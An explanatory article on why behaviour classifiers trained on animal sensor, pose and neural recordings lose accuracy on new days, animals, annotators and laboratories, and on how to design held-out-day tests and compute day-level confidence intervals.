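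Uka and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features, to see what the classifier with all sensors relied on. The bolus's activity reading ranked first in both years, even though the predictions were much worse in 2025. They interpret this as shortcut learning, in which a classifier relies on a relation that holds only in the training conditions. But the classifier had not changed between the two analyses, so it would probably rely on the same features whether or not they were still informative. The drop in score when they added the bolus is better evidence, because it measures the feature's effect on the errors.

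The weather data may have helped within 2024 for two reasons. Cattle stand more in hot weather, a real effect that could carry over to another year. Herds also tend to lie down together, and all animals share the same weather readings, so a classifier could learn that most of the herd was lying down during a particular quarter of an hour in July and apply this to the held-out animal. Leaving out one animal does not prevent this, because the training set still contains data from the rest of the herd at the same minute.

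A second classifier, trained to tell the years apart, had an AUC of 0.99 with all features and 0.69 with movement features alone. The first figure is not surprising, because nine days of weather in one summer are easy to tell from three days in another. The second means that the movement data from the two years overlap a great deal, although Uka and colleagues describe them as clearly separated. In the earlier worked example, an offset that gave the same AUC lowered accuracy from 84 to 74 per cent. Part of the separation could also come from the different animals or from a different share of lying in the data.

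The two AUCs don't show which kind of shift caused the errors. Uka and colleagues call it covariate shift, but it would be concept shift if the same bolus reading corresponded to lying in 2024 and standing in 2025. The poor results with the bolus make this a real possibility.

Other cattle studies found larger losses on new animals. Uka and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Rahman and colleagues in which F1 fell by more than 50 percentage points when the test changed from a stratified split to leave-one-animal-out. For some behaviours it fell from 0.91 to 0.15. They also cite a 2023 study by Bloch and colleagues in which performance dropped from about 94 to 60 per cent on another dataset.

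### Fear in two kinds of chamber

Video classifiers of rodent behaviour usually work from pose data, the tracked positions of body parts such as the nose and the base of the tail. Pose data leave out the lighting and the colour of the cage, so a classifier might transfer well between settings. Chanthongdee, Fuentealba and colleagues tested this in *Comprehensive ethological analysis of fear expression in rats using DeepLabCut and SimBA* (2024), with rats that had learned to associate a tone with an electric shock to the feet. DeepLabCut tracks the body parts, and SimBA trains a random forest for each behaviour.

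In the first setting, the rats were in a 32 by 29 centimetre chamber, where they could press a lever for a sweet drink. In the second, dividers made the chamber smaller to encourage freezing, and there was no lever. For each video, the researchers compared the share of time that the classifier and a human scorer each assigned to a behaviour while the tone played. The table gives the correlation r between the two shares.

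| Behaviour | First setting, mixed training | Second setting, mixed training | Second setting, trained only there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearing | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Freezing | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Sniffing | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Whisking in the air | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.37 |

The classifiers in the middle column had already been trained on videos of the test setting and the test animals. Their "mixed training" used 111 videos from the first setting and 80 from the second. Twenty of those 80 showed the same rats as the test videos and were recorded a few minutes after them in the same session. Chanthongdee and colleagues present the column as a test of transfer to a different experiment, in which the classifiers did well on rearing and freezing but not on sniffing and whisking.

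This matters most for freezing, which was rare in the large chamber. About three quarters of the freezing frames in the training data came from the second setting, so the classifier's high correlation there is weak evidence of transfer. For rearing the share was 28 per cent, which makes the result somewhat more convincing. An earlier version of the classifiers was trained only on videos from the first setting. Chanthongdee and colleagues did not test that version on the second setting, which would have measured transfer directly.

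The right-hand column works like the same-day reference in FALCON. The sniffing classifier did much better when trained only on the second setting, even though it then had about a third as many examples of sniffing. The videos therefore contained enough information to recognise sniffing fairly well, and adding examples from the large chamber made the classifier worse. The researchers suspect that chamber size affects how sniffing looks. The whisking classifier did poorly even when trained only on the second setting, so its low score with mixed training is not good evidence of a failure to transfer.

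With 20 test videos, the correlations are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.46 runs from about 0.02 to 0.75. A correlation also doesn't reflect some kinds of error. For example, a classifier that found exactly half of the sniffing in every video would have an r of 1.

The first version of these classifiers also shows that random splits can overstate performance on new videos. It scored an F1 of at least 0.89 for every behaviour on a randomly held-out fifth of the frames from its training videos. On new videos from the same experiment, its correlations with the human scorer were between 0.00 and 0.32. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, and reduced the problem by using more videos and fewer decision trees.

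### When annotators disagree about a fight

A classifier can lose accuracy in another laboratory even if the mice, cages and cameras are identical, because people there may define the behaviours differently. Such differences are a form of concept shift.

The eight people who labelled Segalin and colleagues' ten test videos disagreed mainly about when a behaviour starts, when close investigation turns into an attack, and whether several short bouts in a row count as one long bout. Two of the eight marked much longer bouts than the rest, and the researchers left those two annotators out of the main analysis. The published agreement between annotators is therefore higher than a laboratory should expect with a new annotator.

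All eight people labelled two of the videos again at least ten months later, to test whether these were lasting differences in style or just carelessness. For attack and close investigation, people agreed better with their own earlier labels than with their colleagues' labels. There was no such difference for mounting, perhaps because it is easier to recognise.

Disagreement about when a behaviour starts affects scores more when bouts are short. Suppose one annotator marks an attack as lasting two seconds, and another marks its start half a second earlier. A classifier that reproduces the first annotator's labels perfectly has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8 on the second annotator's labels, so its F1 score is 0.89. If the first annotator marks the attack as lasting only one second and the half-second difference stays the same, the F1 score drops to 0.80. Segalin and colleagues found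 that videos with shorter bouts had lower agreement between people and lower classifier scores.

Segalin and colleagues found that classifiers trained on several people's labels were less accurate than those trained on a smaller set from one person, so they used one person's labels for the final version of MARS. This makes the classifier consistent, but it also reproduces that person's habits. The final version was about as accurate as the other annotators when judged against that person's labels, though slightly worse for mounting. It scored better, especially for attack, when a frame counted as positive if at least three of six people had marked the behaviour, so some of its apparent errors were probably quirks in one person's labels.

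#### Adapting to five annotators

*The Multi-Agent Behavior Dataset* (Sun, Wild and colleagues, 2021) turned this problem into a public test. The dataset, CalMS21, contains pose data from pairs of mice, with labels for attack, mounting and close investigation. In the first task, one person labelled all the videos. In the second, developers receive an hour of labelled video from each of five other people and must imitate each person's labelling style. All five worked in the same laboratory at Caltech.

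| Method | First task, one annotator | Second task, average of five |
|---|---|---|
| Basic neural network | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Same, with features learned from unlabelled video | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Best entry in the 2021 competition | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The F1 scores, averaged over the three behaviours, fell by only 0.04 to 0.06, but the classifiers had already adapted to each new annotator. A classifier trained only on the first annotator's labels would probably lose more.

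The average also hides large differences between annotators. The best entry averaged 0.89 for the first of the five annotators and 0.70 for the third. During training, it learned a short list of numbers to represent each annotator. The lists for the third and fourth annotators were similar, while those for the other three were different, which suggests that there are recognisable styles. This does not explain why the third annotator's labels were harder to predict. That person's videos may have been harder, or the labels less consistent.

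According to the CalMS21 documentation, the behaviours have no precise, numerical definition that everyone accepts, and people in one laboratory label attacks differently even when they follow the same written descriptions. A low score against a new annotator's labels therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier has failed to recognise the behaviour. Having two people label some of the same videos shows how much disagreement to expect.

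### A competition with data from 15 laboratories

In September 2025 the organisers of CalMS21 launched a larger competition, the third Multi-Agent Behavior (MABe) Challenge. *Competition seeks new algorithms to classify social behavior in animals* (Askham, 2025) reports a first prize of $20,000 for the program that best recognised 36 behaviours, such as sniffing, chasing and freezing, in data from 15 laboratories. All the videos showed mice from above, but the laboratories used different strains and frame rates and tracked different body parts. Ann Kennedy, one of the organisers, said that classifiers trained in one laboratory typically do not work in others. The organisers' earlier *Call for datasets* described behaviour models as "brittle" for the same reason.

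But the competition did not measure how much accuracy a classifier loses in a laboratory it has never seen. Matiounine, who took third place, gave his program a code for each of the 15 laboratories in the test data and found it to be one of the most useful features. He also set a separate threshold for each behaviour in each laboratory. Neither method would have worked for a laboratory with no training data, so all the test laboratories were almost certainly in the training set too.

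Matiounine's final score was 0.529, where 1 is perfect. His program, which averaged six models, had scored 0.564 on held-out parts of the training data. The small difference is also consistent with a test set from familiar laboratories, so unfamiliar laboratories can't explain the low score. Recognising 36 behaviours, many of them probably rare, is hard even with examples from the same laboratory.

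Some of the difficulty came from the labels. Matiounine found that the laboratory code-named AdaptableSnail had mislabelled some of its videos, and leaving them out helped considerably. In data from BoisterousParrot, most behaviours were labelled as lasting a multiple of 15 frames. In data from CautiousGiraffe, many were labelled as lasting exactly nine frames, with the two mice taking turns to attack, although this did not match the mice's movements. He tried to use these patterns to improve his score but gained little. A program that relied on them would have learned one laboratory's way of labelling, which would be useless on data from other laboratories.

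The raw coordinates of the mice in the picture also helped, and Matiounine did not know why. They might carry information about the cage or the camera. In that case they would resemble the weather data in the cattle study, which improved the score only when the test data came from a familiar setting.

To measure the loss in a new laboratory, the organisers would have to withhold all data from some laboratories until the test. Even then, they would need to compare a low score with a reference score, because even a classifier trained in that laboratory would score low if the laboratory's labels were as inconsistent as those from CautiousGiraffe.

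### Encoders trained on many mice

Labelled videos are scarce, but laboratories have plenty of unlabelled ones. Several groups have used these to train encoders, which are neural networks that turn pose data into a list of numbers summarising what the animals are doing. A small classifier then learns from labelled examples which numbers go with which behaviour. If an encoder is trained on data from many laboratories, its summary might depend less on the practices of any one of them.

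In *MICE*, Su, Li and Wu (2026) trained an encoder on six datasets at once, including two from the 2025 competition. The datasets contain one to four mice and have 7 to 27 tracked points on each. The researchers mapped these points to a common set of 12 body parts and marked the missing ones. The table gives macro-F1 in per cent for the version of the encoder that describes each mouse separately, which they tested on all six datasets.

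| Dataset | Encoder trained on this dataset | Encoder trained on all six |
|---|---|---|
| CalMS21 | 79.8 | 81.2 |
| MABe22 | 65.6 | 67.9 |
| CRIM13 | 39.1 | 44.7 |
| NiftyGoldfinch (2025 competition) | 28.6 | 29.1 |
| AdaptableSnail (2025 competition) | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| MouseLockbox | 15.9 | 13.7 |

Adding data from other laboratories improved five of the six scores, but by no more than 6 points. A version that also models the interactions between mice reached 26.8 per cent on AdaptableSnail.

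The difference between 81 per cent on CalMS21 and 23 per cent on AdaptableSnail reflects how hard each dataset is, including how many behaviours it has, how rare they are and how carefully people labelled them. It doesn't show how much is lost by moving to another laboratory, because in every row the encoder had seen pose data from the dataset and the small classifier had learned from its labels. AdaptableSnail is also the laboratory with the mislabelled videos. If a classifier from Caltech scored 20 per cent there, it might have lost very little compared with one trained on local data.

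#### A baseline without training

An encoder is only worth using if it does better than a simple summary of the same poses. Chen (2026), in *Self-supervised behavior encoders rarely beat a training-free baseline*, built such a summary without training a neural network. Chen measured the positions and speeds of each animal's body parts relative to its own position and heading, along with the distance and movement of its nearest neighbours. Chen then calculated averages and other statistics of these measurements over periods from half a second to the whole clip, and a linear classifier used them to predict the behaviour.

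| Method | CalMS21, pairs of mice | MABe22, groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Summary without training | 79.7 | 83.1 |
| hBehaveMAE | 75.9 | 80.3 |
| BAMS | 56.6 | – |
| HiDRA | 83.2 | 75.8 |

HiDRA, the only encoder that beat the summary on pairs of mice, comes from *A community benchmark enables high-resolution, cross-lab quantification of mouse social behavior* (2026), by Marks, Yang and colleagues. Kennedy and Jennifer Sun, both organisers of the competition, are co-authors. HiDRA was trained to predict where the tracked points on two mice would move next, using 9,008 videos, including those from both datasets in the table.

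The summary also beat hBehaveMAE by 3.4 points and BAMS by 24.6 points for a new CalMS21 annotator, and HiDRA was again the best. These differences are between methods on the same annotator, so they don't measure how much each method lost when the annotator changed.

The summary's advantage depends partly on the classifier. A linear classifier uses one frame at a time, but the summary already includes information from the surrounding seconds. When Chen used a small neural network that can combine frames, BAMS matched the summary on CalMS21. An untrained version of BAMS with random weights also matched it, so training the encoder made no detectable difference with this classifier. Training did help hBehaveMAE, by about 14 points.

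With two labelled videos from CalMS21, several encoders did better than the summary, but with eight or more, only HiDRA did. Pretraining may therefore be most useful soon after a laboratory starts labelling its own videos, although CalMS21 comes from a single laboratory and has only 19 test videos for this task.

The summary scored 20.7 points lower on CalMS21 when it used coordinates relative to the camera rather than to each mouse's own body. With camera coordinates, an attack in the left corner looks different from one in the right corner, and the classifier has to learn both. The benefit of body-relative coordinates would probably be at least as large in another laboratory, where the camera and cage are different, but Chen measured it only within one laboratory.

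HiDRA scored 7.3 points below the summary on groups of three mice. It had also trained on those videos, so this did not test it on an unfamiliar laboratory. HiDRA processes mice in pairs, so Chen had to average its output over the pairs in each group. The task also differed from CalMS21, where the classifier has to recognise what two mice are doing at a given moment. The MABe22 task is to identify the strain of the mice and whether the lights are on.

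## How should a held-out-day test be designed, and how precise is its result?

A held-out-day test predicts performance in use only if whatever will be new in use is also new in the test. A laboratory that keeps recording the same animals needs a score for known animals on new days. It needs a score for new animals if it plans to buy more, and a score for new sites if it wants to give the classifier to other laboratories. Baygin and colleagues advise researchers to decide which score they need before they choose a split, because repeating an unsuitable split only makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more stable.

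A random split is appropriate when the classifier will only label frames from videos that are already in its training set. For example, a researcher might label a random tenth of the frames in every video by hand and leave the rest to the classifier. Randomly held-out frames then give a fair estimate of its accuracy. Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023) make this exception for clustered data in general in *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*. If the classifier will also label new videos, the researcher needs to hold out whole videos, days or animals. The usual method is grouped cross-validation, in which the researcher divides the days or animals into parts called folds and, for each fold, trains a classifier on the others and tests it on that one.

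The choice between random and grouped folds matters more for some features than for others. Hornung and colleagues simulated clusters of observations, each with its own mean and its own response to one of five features. When all the features varied freely within clusters, random folds gave slightly lower errors than grouped folds with ten clusters, and about the same errors with 50. When one feature was constant within each cluster, random folds often made the error look much smaller, probably because a constant value helps the model recognise the cluster. Recording days have many features of this kind, such as room temperature, lamp brightness and the position of an electrode.

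### A grid of animals and days

Suppose a laboratory records four mice on the same six days and trains a classifier on data from mice 1 to 3 on days 1 to 4.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse 1 | Train | Train | Train | Train | New day | New day |
| Mouse 2 | Train | Train | Train | Train | New day | New day |
| Mouse 3 | Train | Train | Train | Train | New day | New day |
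| Mouse 4 | New mouse | New mouse | New mouse | New mouse | Both new | Both new |

The grid allows four tests, each for a different use:

- Known mouse, known day: the laboratory holds back some whole sessions from the 12 training cells. The score applies if people label part of each day's recordings and the classifier labels the rest.
- Known mouse, new day: the test uses mice 1 to 3 on days 5 and 6. The score applies to a long experiment with the same mice.
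- New mouse, known day: the test uses mouse 4 on days 1 to 4. The score applies if people label some of the mice recorded on a day and the classifier labels the others.
- New mouse, new day: the test uses mouse 4 on days 5 and 6. The score applies to the next group of mice.

All four tests use the same classifier, so differences between the scores can't come from the training data. But the tests include only two new days and one new mouse, mouse 4, which may be unusual. The laboratory can get more scores by repeating the test with other mice and days held out, but the amount of training data then depends on what is held out. Leaving out one day at a time leaves 20 of the 24 cells for training, and leaving out one mouse at a time leaves 18. A test in which both are new leaves only 15, because it excludes the mouse's whole row and the day's whole column. Part of the lower score in that test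 may come from the smaller training set. Training on 15 cells in every test makes the comparison fair.

The known-mouse test has to hold out a day for all the mice at once, rather than a single cell. If mice 1 to 3 on day 6 stay in the training set, the classifier can learn that day's conditions from them, as it could with the weather in the cattle study. *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (2019) describes holding out all subjects together in repeated measurements, with one fold per time point. This method requires every subject to be measured at the same time points.

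A test of how well a classifier works at new sites holds out all the data from a site. Its precision depends on the number of sites, regardless of how many animals were recorded at each one.

### Should the training set include later days?

Leave-one-day-out testing trains a classifier on all days but one, tests it on the remaining day, and repeats this for every day. Six days of recordings give six scores, each from a classifier trained on five days. For every test day except the last, though, the training set includes later recordings, which nobody would have in real use.

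This does little harm if the days are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The bounded drift in the two monkeys' spike counts came close to meeting this condition. If drift is cumulative, the score is too high, because most held-out days have training days on both sides. In the earlier example of cumulative drift, a threshold halfway between the previous and next days' offsets has an expected accuracy of 84 per cent on the held-out day, compared with 69 per cent for a threshold set 30 days earlier.

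The alternative is to train only on earlier days. With six days of recordings, a laboratory can train on days 1 to 3 and test on day 4, train on days 2 to 4 and test on day 5, and train on days 3 to 5 and test on day 6. This gives three scores from training sets of equal size. Letting the training set grow from one day to five gives five scores, but the benefit of extra training data can then hide the effect of drift.

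The time between training and test should also match the intended use. A laboratory that retrains its classifier once a month needs test days up to a month after the last training day. Hornung and colleagues describe a similar precaution for maps, in which researchers discard the observations in a buffer zone around the test area.

In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured the effects of common testing mistakes on a large collection of public datasets. On 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, ignoring time when splitting the data raised the AUC by 0.023 on average. The average increase was close to zero for datasets without real drift, so the effect depends on how quickly the data change.

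### Five steps

A laboratory that has chosen its split can run the test as follows:

1. Set aside the final test days before building the classifier. If the classifier is meant for future recordings, these should be the latest days.
2. Choose the type of classifier and its settings by testing on other held-out days.
3. In every split, fit the scaling, the feature selection and any other learned step on the training days only.
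4. State which data from the test day the classifier uses, with or without labels, and how many minutes of recording they cover.
5. Calculate a separate score for each test day and publish all of them.

Tuning on held-out days takes many training runs. Suppose a researcher has six days of recordings, holds out one for testing and wants to compare ten settings. The researcher trains each setting five times, leaving out a different one of the five remaining days each time, then trains the best setting on all five and tests it once on the sixth. Repeating this with each day as the test day takes 6 × (5 × 10 + 1) = 306 runs, by a formula from Baygin and colleagues. The best setting may differ between test days, in which case the average score describes the whole procedure, including the choice of settings.

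Choosing a classifier by its score on the test data can inflate that score considerably. In Roth's comparison, the classifier that scored best of ten on the test data had an AUC 0.040 higher on average than one picked at random. Some of this difference was real, because some classifiers were better than others. A second experiment isolated the effect of luck by training the same type of classifier with ten random seeds and reporting the best result. This raised the AUC by 0.137 with 50 observations, 0.056 with 1,000 and only 0.005 with 10,000. A handful of test days contains few independent units, so it is probably more like the small datasets.

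By contrast, Roth found that fitting the scaling on all the data, including the test set, made no measurable difference. But Roth's main collection of datasets consists of independent observations, so the training and test data have much the same mean and spread anyway. Selecting features on all the data raised the AUC by 0.018 on average in datasets with many features relative to the number of observations.

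Recordings from several days offer further ways to make this mistake. For example, a researcher might keep only the electrodes whose signals changed least over the whole experiment, including the test day. The researcher has then used the test day to find features that carry over to it. The score overestimates how well the classifier would work on a later day, because that day's data would not be available when the electrodes were chosen.

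Camilleri, Bains and Williams (2024), in *Of Mice and Mates*, took more care with their classifier for mice living in groups of three. They put each cage in only one of the training, validation and test sets, and scaled the brightness of the videos with values from the data used to tune the network. They also modelled how cage-mates behave together and scored this model on each cage separately. Using one model for all cages instead of one per cage lowered the measure of fit by 4.8 per cent on average, but by 7 and 11 per cent for two cages. Reporting only the average would have hidden those two cages, which the team then examined as possible outliers.

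### Why normalising a test day counts as recalibration

Many researchers subtract each day's mean from its recordings and divide by that day's standard deviation before training or testing. Doing this on the test day uses data from that day, even though it requires no labels. In the worked example with two classes and one feature, subtracting the mean of a day with an offset of 1 raises the accuracy from 74 to 84 per cent. The higher score is for a recalibrated classifier and should be reported separately from zero-shot scores.

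A test can also make this kind of recalibration look better than it would be in use. The mean of a whole day is available only when the day is over, so a classifier that has to respond from the first minute can't use it. The mean is also distorted when one class becomes more common. If class B makes up 70 per cent of the day's data instead of half, accuracy after subtracting the mean is 78 per cent rather than 84. A test in which both classes are equally common every day would not reveal this problem.

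In *MultiDiffNet*, Zhang, Shapovalenko and colleagues (2025) normalise the features of an EEG-decoding network. For people in the training set, they use statistics from the training data. For new people, they use statistics from each person's own calibration trials, and they say this simulates realistic use. That is reasonable if every new user will record such trials, but it means the scores for new people are not zero-shot results.

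A realistic test computes the mean and standard deviation from data a user would already have, such as the first five minutes of the day, and excludes those minutes from the score.

### New sessions from familiar days

*Representing Short-Term Movement to Reveal Animal Identity and Learning Progress* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026) shows why testing on a new session is not the same as testing on a new day. The study tracked the nose, neck and body of rats in a Y-shaped maze and trained an encoder, TRAIL, to summarise three seconds of movement in 16 numbers. Simple models then used these numbers to predict which rat was moving, which day it was and how well the rat had learned its task. The main analysis covers six rats on five consecutive days, usually with four sessions a day of about ten minutes each.

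The team split these recordings in three ways. The table gives the accuracy in identifying the rat (chance is 17 per cent) and the mean squared error in predicting the recording day. BAMS is one of the encoders the team compared with their own.

| Test data | Training data | Rat identified, TRAIL | Rat identified, BAMS | Error in day, TRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 15% of every session | First 80% of every session | 84% | 64% | 1.26 |
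| Last session of every day | Earlier sessions of every day | – | – | 1.76 |
| Day 5 | Days 1 to 3 | 75% | 39% | – |

Always predicting the middle of the five days gives a squared error of about 2. TRAIL's error was 0.74 below this when training and test data came from the same sessions, but only about 0.25 below it when the team held out whole sessions. Some of the difference arises because the second split used only 55 of the 115 sessions for training. The rest suggests that the encoder relied partly on features specific to each session.

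The second split still doesn't test new days, because all five days are in the training set. If someone nudged the camera on the second day, the shift would appear in both the training and test sessions from that day. A good score means the classifier can handle another session from a familiar day. This problem matters most when the model predicts the day itself. The team fitted a separate model for each rat, and each rat has only one first day, one second day and so on. Changes in the equipment are therefore confounded with changes caused by learning, and holding out sessions can't separate them.

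The third split is a true held-out-day test. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues trained on days 1 to 3, used day 4 to choose how strongly to regularise the final models, and tested on day 5. In the first split, TRAIL identified the rat 88 per cent of the time on day 5. Comparing the two splits on day 5 alone is fairer and gives a loss of 13 percentage points instead of 9. Some of this loss comes from training on less data, and the first split tested only the end of each session.

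TRAIL led BAMS by 20 points in the first split and by 36 in the held-out-day test, although the team used slightly different versions of both encoders there. A reader who saw only the first result would have underestimated the difference on a new day.

The held-out-day test covers the rats' identity and the number of rewards they earned, but not how well they had learned the task. It also has only one test day per rat, always the fifth. The 139,875 test windows give a precise estimate of accuracy on those six days, but they can't show how much accuracy would vary between new days.

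In another experiment, the team trained the encoder on ten rats and used it for four others. They recalibrated the system for each new rat with labelled data from the first part of its recordings, then tested it on later parts. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the system would work on a rat with no labelled data.

### How precise is an average over five days?

Suppose a laboratory trains a classifier once and tests it on five later days, with 1,000 observations a day. The classifier's daily accuracies are 0.81, 0.78, 0.84, 0.62 and 0.75, which average 0.76.

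If all 5,000 observations were independent, the standard error of the average would be

√(0.76 × 0.24 / 5,000) = 0.006.

The 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, or 0.76 ± 0.01. But four of the five days lie outside this interval, and one is 14 points below the average. The independent units here are the five days, so the calculation has to start from their scores:

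1. The scores differ from their average by 0.05, 0.02, 0.08, −0.14 and −0.01.
2. The squares of these differences add up to 0.0290. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of days, gives a variance of 0.00725 and a standard deviation of 0.085.
3. The standard error of the average is 0.085 / √5 = 0.038.
4. With only five days, the standard deviation is itself uncertain, so the multiplier comes from the t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. It is 2.78 instead of 1.96.
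5. The interval is 0.76 ± 2.78 × 0.038, or about 0.65 to 0.87.

This interval is for the average over many days like these five. A user may care more about tomorrow, and a single day varies more than an average. The interval for one further day is

0.76 ± 2.78 × 0.085 × √(1 + 1/5) = 0.76 ± 0.26.

The range runs from about 0.50 to above 1, so its upper limit is capped at 1. With two equally common classes, 0.50 is no better than guessing.

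#### The effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give the same standard error. Here it is 0.76 × 0.24 / 0.038², or about 126. The actual sample of 5,000 observations is about 40 times larger, a ratio called the design effect.

For days with m observations each, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the intraclass correlation of the errors. With 1,000 observations a day, a correlation of only 0.04 gives a design effect of about 40. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests how well language models recommend maintenance for industrial machines. It has almost the same design effect because its questions come in groups of about 45, each based on one rule, and the correlation within groups is about 0.9. Correcting for this grouping reduces the effective sample size to about 130 and widens the interval for an accuracy of 75 per cent from ±1.2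 to ±7.5 percentage points.

An effective sample size based on five days is only a rough estimate. If the days' scores follow a normal distribution, the data are compatible with a between-day standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.24, so the effective sample size could be anywhere from 15 to 350.

Labelling more observations from the same days barely narrows the interval. The expected interval is 0.76 ± 0.12 with 100 observations a day and ± 0.11 with 1,000, provided the 100 are spread over the day so that they aren't near-copies of each other. With the same variation between days, testing on ten days would narrow the interval to ± 0.06, and testing on 20 would narrow it to ± 0.04. A laboratory that can label 5,000 observations should therefore take them from as many days as possible.

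If the test covers several animals on the same days, both numbers limit the precision. Suppose scores vary between mice with a standard deviation of 0.08, and between days by the same amount. If every mouse is present on every day, the standard error of the average is approximately

√(0.08² / number of mice + 0.08² / number of days).

With four mice and six days, this is 0.052. With sixty days it falls only to 0.041, because there are still only four mice.

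#### If the order of the days matters

All these intervals assume that the days are exchangeable with each other and with the future days to which the result will apply. This means that any order of the day scores is as likely as any other, though the scores can differ. A new camera, a change of season or a slowly ageing sensor breaks this assumption.

If the five scores are listed by date, the two lowest are from the last two days. This would happen by chance one time in ten, so it is weak evidence of a decline. A straight line fitted to the scores falls by almost 3 points a day and predicts 0.68 for the sixth day instead of 0.76. Five days are too few to tell which prediction is better, but plotting the scores by date shows readers that the question is open.

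#### Resampling whole days

Resampling (the bootstrap) gives an interval without a formula, which is useful for measures such as macro-F1. A program draws five days at random from the five test days, with replacement, so some days can appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the score from all the observations of the chosen days and repeats this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95 per cent of the scores. Resampling single observations would treat those from the same day as independent and give the misleading ± 0.01 again.

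The example has only five days, so there are few enough combinations to calculate the bootstrap interval exactly. It runs from 0.68 to 0.82, which is narrower than the t distribution's 0.65 to 0.87. With so few days, the bootstrap interval is too narrow, partly because a third of the draws leave out the worst day.

Clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for tests with groups of related questions, have the same weakness. In their basic form they give a standard error of 0.034 here, and multiplying it by the usual 1.96 gives an interval of 0.76 ± 0.07. In the simulations of clustered data in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. The t interval is a simple alternative when there are only a few days.

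The meaning of the interval also depends on which unit is resampled. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues resampled whole rats, which gives an interval of 76 to 91 per cent for TRAIL's accuracy in identifying rats in the first split. This interval describes how the average might change with other rats, but not with other days.

#### Cross-validation folds share training data

In the example, the laboratory tested one classifier on five days. If it had used leave-one-day-out testing instead, the five scores would have come from five classifiers, any two of which would have shared three of their four training days. Each day would have been a test day for one classifier and a training day for the other four. O'Connell and Speiser (2026) base their analysis in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* on these two roles. An unusual day gets an unusual score and also changes the classifiers that produce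 the other scores.

The scores are therefore correlated. Let σ² be the variance of one day's score, γ the covariance between two days' scores and K the number of days. The variance of the average is

(σ² − γ) / K + γ.

The usual calculation divides the variance of the observed scores by K, which estimates only the first term. *Estimating the standard error of cross-Validation-Based estimators of classifier performance* (2019) analyses this bias for error rates, following work by Bengio and Grandvalet. If the correlation between the scores in the example were 0.1, the correct standard error would be 0.047 instead of 0.038, and the interval would run from about 0.63 to 0.89.

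One cannot simply estimate γ from the five scores and add it. According to *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009), no variance estimator is unbiased for every distribution of the data. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) points out that this result applies to a single run of cross-validation and that several independent runs avoid it. For recordings, an independent run would require a new set of days, since dividing the same five days differently adds no information about other days.

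Ignoring the correlation can make intervals far too narrow. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, simulated 90 observations with 1,000 features. Their 90 per cent intervals missed the true error 31 per cent of the time instead of 10, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended coverage. On real datasets, Roth found that 95 per cent intervals from five folds contained the reference value only 55 per cent of the time with the usual multiplier, and 70 per cent with one from the t distribution.

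Roth's figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the reference values came from the other half of each dataset and had sampling errors of their own. If these were as large as the errors of cross-validation, even a correct t interval would have contained the reference value only 88 per cent of the time. That does not explain the remaining gap between 88 and 70 per cent. The gap may be smaller for recording days if most of the variation in scores comes from the test days themselves, but the width of a leave-one-day-out interval is best treated as a minimum.

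Statisticians disagree about whether leaving out one unit at a time makes the estimate less precise. Hornung and colleagues say it does and advise against the method, citing standard textbooks. O'Connell and Speiser prove that, under fairly general conditions, the method gives the smallest variance of any division into equal folds. Their proof assumes independent observations, so for recordings it would at best apply when each observation is a whole day. With only five or six days, leave-one-day-out also helps by keeping the training sets as large as possible.

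Cross-validation also does not estimate exactly the accuracy of the finished classifier. Bates and colleagues prove that, for ordinary linear regression, it estimates the average error over many possible training sets better than it estimates the error of the particular model that was fitted. Leave-one-day-out testing is therefore well suited to comparing methods, but a laboratory that wants to know how well one particular classifier works should test that classifier on days it has set aside.

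#### Comparing two classifiers

The difference between two classifiers' scores can be estimated much more precisely than either score, because a bad day tends to lower both. Suppose a second classifier scores 0.83, 0.79, 0.87, 0.66 and 0.77 on the five days. Its average is 0.784, well inside the first classifier's interval, but it beats the first classifier every day, by 0.02, 0.01, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.02. Applying the same five steps to these differences gives an average advantage of 0.024, with an interval from 0.010 to 0.038.

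The day has to remain the unit of analysis here too. *DiagnosticIQ* compares its two best models with and without treating every question as independent, and assuming independence made the p-value about three times too small.

#### The worst day

A report should include the worst day's score along with the average. An average of 0.76 could come from five days at 0.76 or from four better days and one at 0.62, and the difference matters for an experiment that depends on every session. It also helps to say what happened on the worst day and whether a same-day reference of the kind used in FALCON was low too.

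If the days are exchangeable, the five test days and the next day are all equally likely to have the worst score, so there is a one in six chance that the next day will be worse than all five test days. This holds for any distribution of scores, whereas the interval down to 0.50 relies on a normal distribution. The laboratory would need 19 test days to bring the chance down to one in 20.

The lowest daily score also tends to fall as the number of test days grows, because a longer test is more likely to include a bad day. A minimum of 0.62 over five days is therefore not comparable with a minimum of 0.60 over 50 days, and the classifier tested on 50 days is probably more reliable.

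## What reduces the loss on new days?

Methods for reducing the loss differ mainly in what data they need from the new day. Some change only the training and need none. Others use unlabelled recordings, and some need labels or a good guess at them.

Adding a second feature to the worked example shows how much the loss on new days can fall. The new feature separates classes A and B as well as the first one does, with means of −1 and +1 and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, but it has no offset between days. The first feature keeps its daily offset, which also has a standard deviation of 1.

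| Method | Average accuracy on a new day |
|---|---|
| Train on one day, however many observations | 84% |
| Use only the stable feature | 84% |
| Train on many days | 89% |
| Train on one day and subtract each day's mean | 92% |

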